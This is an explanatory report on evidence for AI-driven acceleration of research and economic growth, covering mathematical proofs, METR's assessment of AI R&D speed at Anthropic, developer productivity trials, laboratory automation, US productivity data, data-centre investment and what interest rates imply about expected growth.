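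Claude took six weeks to produce its proof, while Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, spent almost 12 years on his own proof without AI. But Masullo's 900-page draft came out on the same day as Claude's proof. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds the draft credible and sees no major gaps. If it holds up, mathematicians would have had a proof at about the same time without AI, so Claude may have sped up the field by only a few months on this problem.

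To measure research productivity, a forecaster would also need to know how much computing AI used on problems it failed to solve. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list the Navier–Stokes proof among achievements that currently have high computing costs. They conservatively expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a $1 million run would cost about $4,000 after four years.

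AI still stalls on some problems. Four of the seven Millennium problems remain open, including P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes slower progress on elliptic curves. AI-assisted searches raised the record "rank" of a curve, a measure of how many rational solutions it has, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and whether ranks have any limit is still unknown.

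Mathematicians can also have a proof before they understand it. They had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so they value its proof mainly for the new methods they hope to learn from it. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments, and Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. The original is too long for anyone to read, but a 76,000-line version appeared five days later, so the delay may shrink quickly. For now, people's reading speed is a bottleneck.

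### What AI companies report about their own speed

The most careful estimate for AI research comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The main result, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Benchmark scores measure research progress better in AI than in other fields, because better models are what AI research produces. METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

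METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the speedup. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, but METR calls the 80 percent figure very uncertain.

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI finds that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have improved two to three times as fast as other models. This new kind of model could explain part of the faster progress on benchmarks, and METR accepts that causes other than AI-assisted research probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

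Outsiders can't fully check the assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to make its research look faster. But the bias doesn't run only in that direction, because METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

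Employees give much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that 130 research staff gave a median estimate of fourfold output in March. Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Outside the AI companies, technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave median estimates that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

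| Measure | Compared with no AI or an earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their output, October 2026 | 12 times |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, spring 2026 | 8 times |
| Anthropic research staff's estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Technical workers' estimate of the value of their work | 1.4–2 times |
| Anthropic's pace of progress on benchmarks | 1.9 times |
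| The part of that pace due to AI, on METR's estimate | 1.7 times |

The figures of 12 and 1.7 can both be right. Ho and Whitfill estimated that researchers account for a third of research spending. With that share and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, making researchers 12 times as productive speeds up research overall by a factor of 1.7 if the budget can shift towards computing, and 1.4 if it can't.

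Companies and critics disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times, and cites a model that implies about eight times. Anthropic has suggested roughly ten times the gain it observes, or about 40 times. The formula gives 8 times at σ = 1 and 68 times at σ = 0.5, so the dispute looks like the familiar one about bottlenecks.

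Some of the bottlenecks are already visible. Human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At OpenAI, AI agents now work 3.1 standard workdays for every human workday, but someone had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. The need for human involvement may shrink, since Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

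Anthropic also describes a rare direct comparison of the results and costs of human researchers and AI agents, on the task of improving how a weak AI model supervises a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between poor and perfect supervision in about a week. AI agents closed 97 percent, using $18,000 of computing. At $450,000 a year each, two researchers would cost about the same for that week, so the agents achieved roughly four times as much per dollar. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

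### Why self-reports mislead

Most of the evidence on self-reports comes from software developers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints METR's summary of its 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. They overestimated their speed with AI by about half. If other technical workers misjudge theirs by as much, the threefold speed in METR's survey would be about twofold.

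Those developers used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's. METR (2026) ran a follow-up from August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the original group and 4 percent less for the new group, but both uncertainty ranges include no effect.

The trial probably missed the largest gains. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they left some tasks out because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. If a developer has one task like that and ten that take 2 hours with or without AI, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, a speed-up of 1.8. A trial that covers only the ten other tasks would find no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard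 to record the time spent on each task. METR thinks its results are probably a lower bound on the speed-up.

Other methods err in the opposite direction. METR's (2026) analysis of staff members' sessions with a coding agent leaves out everything people do without AI, and it compares the agent with a typical expert, who would be slower than the specialist doing the job. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to them.

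Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times as much code implies that researchers produce more than twice as much overall. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The most common error is to treat the gain people report for themselves as the speed-up of their whole field. A forecast probably makes this error if its figure comes from a poll or a count of code and it includes no measure of the field's progress.

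### Laboratory science

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had run more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 percent compared with the best earlier result. That is a real gain in output, but the companies didn't test how well human scientists or ordinary optimisation software would have done with the same robots, so we don't know how much of it came from AI.

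*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial from the same month, gave 153 novices a core set of laboratory tasks and let about half of them use AI. Four of the 77 with AI finished the whole set, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and pooling the tasks suggests success was 1.4 times as likely with AI (range 0.74 to 2.6). So few people finished the set that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It is also weak evidence of how much AI helps professionals, because novices lack experienced scientists' manual skills.

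AlphaFold provides better evidence of how AI affects professional scientists. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental protein structures. A gain of this kind is plausible because a predicted shape makes experimental data easier to interpret. But laboratories that adopted the tool early may already have been growing faster, and better structures haven't yet led to better results in trials of AI-designed drugs.

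In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed. The robots worked quickly, but identifying what they had made was the bottleneck.

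### The study that MIT disowned

For six months, the most widely cited evidence of a large gain from AI in laboratory science came from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper described a company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. It reported that the tool led to 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patent applications and 17 percent more product prototypes. Prominent economists praised the paper.

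In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper had looked like the best evidence against the prediction that experimental fields would speed up slowly, but forecasters should give its figures no weight. The figures still circulate in summaries written before the announcement. A forecast that AI raises materials discovery by 44 percent is almost certainly using them, even if it cites no source.

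### Comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't

Studies of published papers cover far more scientists than any trial. The study of 41 million papers from 1980 to 2025 found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) looked for signs of AI writing in about two million preprints. It found that scientists' output rose by 24 to 89 percent after they started using AI to write, depending on their field and background.

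Some of this gap would appear even if AI had no effect, because researchers can identify AI users only from scientists' published papers. Suppose half of scientists publish one paper a year and half publish four, and each paper has a 20 percent chance of showing signs of AI. A scientist with one paper then has a 20 percent chance of counting as a user, and one with four has a 59 percent chance. The users average 3.2 papers and the others 2.0, a gap of 60 percent. Comparing each scientist's output before and after adoption, as Kusumegi and colleagues do, removes lasting differences between people, but the results may still be biased because scientists may take up AI when they have several papers to write.

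More papers also don't mean more ideas. Kusumegi and colleagues find that complex, polished writing used to be associated with better papers, but among papers written with AI it is associated with weaker ones. These studies show that AI speeds up writing, but they are poor evidence about whether it speeds up discovery.

### Whether the thinking fields sped up first

So far, the order of fields by how much AI has sped them up matches the task model, in which the ceiling on speedup is far higher for mathematics than for drug research. AI has settled mathematical problems that had been open for generations. AI research, where experiments need scarce computing, has about doubled its pace at one company. No sound study shows a large gain for whole laboratory projects.

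Differences in models and users exaggerate the contrast. The novices in the biology trial used models from mid-2025, while Alpöge, an expert, used one from late 2026. AI companies have also put much more effort into mathematics and code than into hands-on lab work, so their choices account for some of the gap.

A rival explanation is that AI speeds up work that a computer can check. Lean can check a proof and tests can check a program, so companies can train models on millions of attempts. Faster progress in mathematics fits both explanations, because mathematics is pure thought and also easy to check. Evidence from history and philosophy could distinguish them, because both fields consist almost entirely of thinking and no program can check their results. If they lag as far behind as biology does, a forecaster should estimate how much of a field's work a computer can check, as well as how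 much of it is thinking.

The prediction capped the gain in drug research at 2.8 times if AI did tasks worth 40 percent of spending. A randomized trial would count directly against it if experienced laboratory scientists using current models produced four times as many confirmed results per dollar. That would mean either that AI and robots were doing tasks worth much more than 40 percent of spending, or that σ was well above 0.5.

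In mathematics, the test is whether the 2026 pace lasts. Mathematicians could draw up a list of open problems now, record the cost of AI's attempts at each one, including failed attempts, and count how many it solves each year. If solutions per dollar fell back to their earlier level within a few years, AI would mostly have solved a backlog of problems that were already within reach.

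## Checking whether growth has sped up, and what forecasters and markets expect

Faster research shows up in national statistics only after firms and workers adopt what it produces. In late 2026, US growth is good by recent standards and world growth is ordinary. Most of the evidence so far points to causes other than AI for the US pickup.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). An annual rate shows how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted all year, so it magnifies temporary swings. The rate was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

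Annual growth figures are steadier. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects US growth of 2.5 percent in 2026, easing to 2.2 percent in 2028, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). It expects world growth of 3.2 percent in 2026 and 3.3 percent in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Neither forecast includes a large acceleration.

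Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is the more useful series because it removes the effect of longer hours and more workers. In US business outside farming, it rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. Worldwide, productivity growth has been slowing. It was 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s and 1.1 percent in the 2010s, and is expected to be 0.8 percent in this decade, according to World Bank figures quoted in the Uruguayan weekly Búsqueda.

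The timing of the US pickup makes it hard to credit to AI, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI.

CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers an explanation other than AI for the faster productivity growth. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then let the surplus go. If a firm has 100 workers and needs 95, cutting five raises output per worker by about 5 percent with no new technology, and the gain happens only once. Industries that kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most, while none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries' productivity growth sped up. The San Francisco Fed's separate measure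 of TFP, which removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder, grew only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

This is good evidence about 2022 to 2024 but weaker evidence about 2026, because the industry data end in 2024, when AI tools could do far less, and a single year of adjusted TFP is noisy. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at a 3.7 percent rate while hours rose 0.1 percent, so falling hours don't explain that quarter's productivity growth.

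### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP because companies spend money building it, or because people produce more by using it. The growth models project only the second kind of gain.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much data centre construction adds to US output. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports, which add nothing to US output. The remaining quarter is about 0.3 percent of GDP, matching his simulation. Including the stock market boom, which leads shareholders to spend more, raises the total to 0.6 percent.

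Both figures are rises in the level of GDP since mid-2024. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm quoted in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026), estimates AI investment's contribution to growth at about 0.3 percentage points in both 2025 and 2026, roughly twice Furman's estimate excluding the stock market. Imports greatly affect either calculation. In the third quarter of 2026, US investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026), citing the International Monetary Fund, reports that much of the manufacturing boom is in Taiwan and South Korea, which supply almost two thirds of the extra trade in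 computing hardware.

Estimates of the gain from using AI are smaller still. British firms think AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5 percent in three years, or 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, according to a Bank of England report described in CafeF's *Ngân hàng Trung ương Anh dội "gáo nước lạnh"* (2026), a Vietnamese news article. The Bank estimates that new AI activity accounts for nearly a fifth of British growth since the start of 2026, but most of it comes from companies that develop and install AI.

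The one-line formula from the growth projections gives a similar answer for the United States. In mid-2026 AI does 1.4 percent of people's work, labor earns 60 percent of income, and each use of AI saves 26 to 36 percent of the cost, or 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms. The total gain in TFP so far is therefore between 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30 = 0.25 percent and 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.45 = 0.38 percent, which is too small to see in the yearly statistics. The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year if people use it more widely and intensively.

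If AI use were already raising output, the industries that use it most should be pulling ahead. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in that sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Some of that growth probably comes from selling AI rather than using it, since firms can sell subscriptions to many more customers with few extra hours of work. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares broader groups of industries. Those most exposed to AI have faster productivity growth, but the trends in all groups have been fairly consistent over time.

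Record investment does not prove that AI is making the economy more productive, though forecasters often cite it as proof. A forecast probably makes this mistake if it relies on data-centre spending and never mentions output per hour. Construction adds to growth only while spending is rising, so a buildout that levelled off at 1.6 percent of GDP would soon add nothing. If the buildout and the stock gains both vanished, US growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower the year after.

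### Adoption, and the lag with electricity and computers

Measures of AI use depend heavily on the survey question. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in December 2026, and the share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing. A firm counts as a user if it used AI in the past two weeks, so a company with one employee using AI counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations. Gallup surveyed employees and found that 53 percent used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

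In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 89 percent said they had seen no change in labour productivity over the previous three years, according to CafeF. The OECD reports that most firms that have adopted AI have not yet reorganised their work around it.

Electricity followed the same pattern. Late nineteenth-century factories drove all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied under 5 percent of American factories' mechanical power in 1899 and about half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, four decades after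 the first power stations.

Between 1987 and 1995, US productivity grew only about 1.5 percent a year, even though computers were already common in offices. Growth sped up in the late 1990s. Joël Blit, an economist quoted in Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP*, contrasts the bookseller Barnes & Noble, which used the internet to track its stock, with Amazon, which used it to redesign bookselling.

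The redesign also hides gains while it is under way, because the hours staff spend rebuilding a process produce nothing the statistics count. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises. Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the features of technologies that transform whole economies, but that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies.

AI may spread faster than electricity did, because most offices already have the computers and networks it needs. Firms might also need to reorganize less for an AI that could do an entire job, since they could assign it work much as they do a remote employee. But they still have to check its work and decide who is liable for its mistakes.

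### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

The economist William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) whether the data showed signs of approaching explosive growth. His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing and everything else. If σ is above one, cheaper computing takes a growing share of spending, and its rapid improvement comes to dominate the economy. These changes should be visible in the data long before growth explodes.

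The table gives five of the traces he looked for. The recent figures come from The Tribune, CSIS and Furman.

| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Nordhaus's finding | Recent US data |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | No | 2.2% a year since 2019, up from 1.5%, but little of it clearly from technology |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Labour's share of business output is 53.0%, the lowest since 1947 |
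| Capital grows faster than output | No | Capital input slowed up to 2025; investment outside AI has fallen as a share of GDP |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Yes | Yes, with record spending on data centres |
| Wage growth accelerates | No | Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in the past year |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, because most signs were absent and the two that were present were developing slowly. In recent data, those two signs are clearly present, and the productivity sign, which was absent before, may now be present.

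The fall in labour's share is weak evidence for an explosion, though it is the most striking change. The share had been falling since about 2000, before modern AI, and economists blame several causes, including the market power of large firms. It would also fall if automation merely outpaced wages for a few years, as it does in the 2030 scenarios. The 53 percent figure covers business only, so it isn't comparable with the 60 percent those scenarios start from.

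Computing's share of income is more direct evidence about σ, and its fall since about 2000 points to a σ below one. Charles Jones's chart of that share ends in 2025, so it misses most of the boom. If the extra spending of 1.3 percent of GDP continues and investors only earn it back, computing's share will rise from about 3 percent to at least 4.3 percent, around its old peak. A higher share would mean that AI was taking over new tasks faster than falling prices were shrinking the income share of the tasks it already did. If the spending continues but the share stays flat, investors will lose a lot of money.

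### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer a test that doesn't have to wait for the gains. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish start from how people save. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 30 years has little reason to put money aside now, and good reason to borrow. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, go up. The usual formula is

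real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

where γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1 percent and γ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent implies 11 percent. Fear of extinction pushes rates up too, because saving for a future that may not come is pointless. The three economists find that real long-term rates have tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and they conclude that markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon.

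Suppose investors think there is some chance of a boom in which growth stays at 2 percent for ten years and then rises to 10 percent for the next twenty. The table gives the real rate on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years.

| Chance of the boom | Real 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 10 percent chance of a boom barely raises the interest rate. However extreme the boom, that chance can add at most 0.35 percentage points, because the most a boom can do is make the bond worthless if it happens. The test can therefore rule out that investors are confident of a boom, but not that they think one is possible.

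Investors as a group are evidently not counting on a boom. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5 percent in 2025, close to the no-boom row. Bond yields then surged in 2026, but for several ordinary reasons. Inflation reached 3.8 percent in October, governments are borrowing heavily, and the Federal Reserve raised rates in September for the first time in three years, according to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026). US housing investment, which is very sensitive to interest rates, fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Real rates near 8 percent would have done far more damage.

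Investors could still be wrong, and interest rates could be low even if they expect fast growth. The formula linking rates to growth assumes that savers share in the growth. A worker who expects AI to enrich shareholders and take her job will save more, which pulls rates down. Rates could also stay low if people expect AI to invent things they will badly want to buy, as in Trammell's argument about new goods. Extra money would still be valuable to them later, so they would have less reason to spend early. Conversely, companies borrowing to build data centres can push rates up even if nobody expects faster growth.

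Share prices show that investors are very optimistic about AI companies. Furman calculates that seven firms account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Investors who expected the whole economy to boom would probably have bid up the rest of the market more, although they may expect a boom in which AI firms keep most of the profits.

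### What economists and the public expect

In October 2026 the Financial Times polled 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. According to Búsqueda, which republished the article, 54 percent said that many or almost all G20 countries would see important economic benefits and significant productivity gains from AI over the next decade. Most also expected no large or lasting rise in unemployment.

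The question didn't specify how much growth would rise, so an economist who expects an extra 0.4 points a year could agree, and so could one who expects an extra 10. The 54 percent is also only about 51 people, whom the newspaper did not choose at random. The poll is decent evidence that economists no longer expect AI to fizzle, but it provides almost no evidence about double-digit growth.

Korinek and colleagues asked a representative sample of 10,980 US adults more precise questions. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight thinking tasks of increasing difficulty, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, whether it would automate work or assist workers, and how long someone who lost a job would take to find another. They then ran their model on the median answers. In the model, GDP was about 8 percent higher by 2030 than without AI, close to the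 result in their substantial scenario.

Nobody in that sample forecast GDP, so the 8 percent depends on both the public's answers and the model. If people who expect very capable AI tend to expect slow adoption, multiplying the median answers also overstates the gain the typical person expects.

The British companies that credit AI with 0.1 to 0.2 points a year so far expect it to add about 0.9 points a year over the next three years. The expected gain is at least four times the gain so far. This may reflect better AI, but companies also tend to underestimate how long reorganising takes.

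Staff at AI companies expect much faster growth than most economists do, partly because they work in software and AI research, which AI is transforming and where little besides computing limits progress. They have also used models that outsiders haven't seen, which gives them relevant information, but many own shares in their employers, which is a reason for caution. Economists weigh each field by its share of spending, and they start from 150 years of 2 percent annual growth and the slow spread of electricity and computers.

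The main question is whether firms must still redesign their work, build capacity and find customers before they benefit from very capable AI. If they must, the history economists cite is a good guide to the delay. If firms can use AI like an extra employee, forecasts based on that history would overestimate the delay, because the history is mostly of tools that needed people to operate them.

### Readings that would separate the slow path from the fast one

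A boom would show up quickly in productivity statistics, but a modest gain would take decades to detect. Assume that yearly productivity growth typically differs from its trend by about 1.3 percentage points, a rough figure for recent decades. An increase stands out when it is at least twice the uncertainty in the average, which takes (2 × 1.3 / increase)² years of data. An extra 3 points of growth a year would show up within one year, an extra point in about seven, and an extra half point in 27. A forecaster who expects a gain at the top of the OECD's range will therefore be unable to confirm it from the national total.

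The industry figures should show sooner whether growth has sped up. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries that are highly exposed to AI and those that aren't. The next table gives rough markers for the rest of the decade. The slow path resembles the modest scenario for 2030, and the fast path resembles the substantial scenario or anything beyond it.

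| Reading | Late 2026 | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth | 2.5% expected for the year | 2–2.5% | Above 5% by 2029 |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.1% | About 2% | Above 4%, two years running |
| Productivity lead of industries exposed to AI | Fairly steady | Widens by less than a point a year | Widens by several points a year |
| Data-centre spending above trend | 1.3% of GDP | Levels off near 2% | Several times higher and still rising |
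| Computing's share of business income | About 3% | Returns to its old peak at most | Well above 4.3% |
| Real long-term interest rates | Little sign of a boom | 2–3% | Up by 2 points or more, with inflation under control |

Investment may be the most informative indicator for the next two years, because construction must come before output. The arithmetic used for the 2030 scenarios implies extra investment of about 2 percent of GDP a year in the modest scenario and about 14 percent in the substantial one. Present spending fits the modest scenario. Cheaper chips would reduce the investment required, so forecasters should track the quantity of computing as well as its cost.

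A jump in output per hour doesn't by itself show that growth has sped up if hours are collapsing. After the 2008 financial crisis, productivity spiked because firms cut staff faster than output fell. In the late 1990s, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year while employment kept growing. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, hours may fall during a real boom too, so the test is whether output is growing faster than it did before the job losses began.
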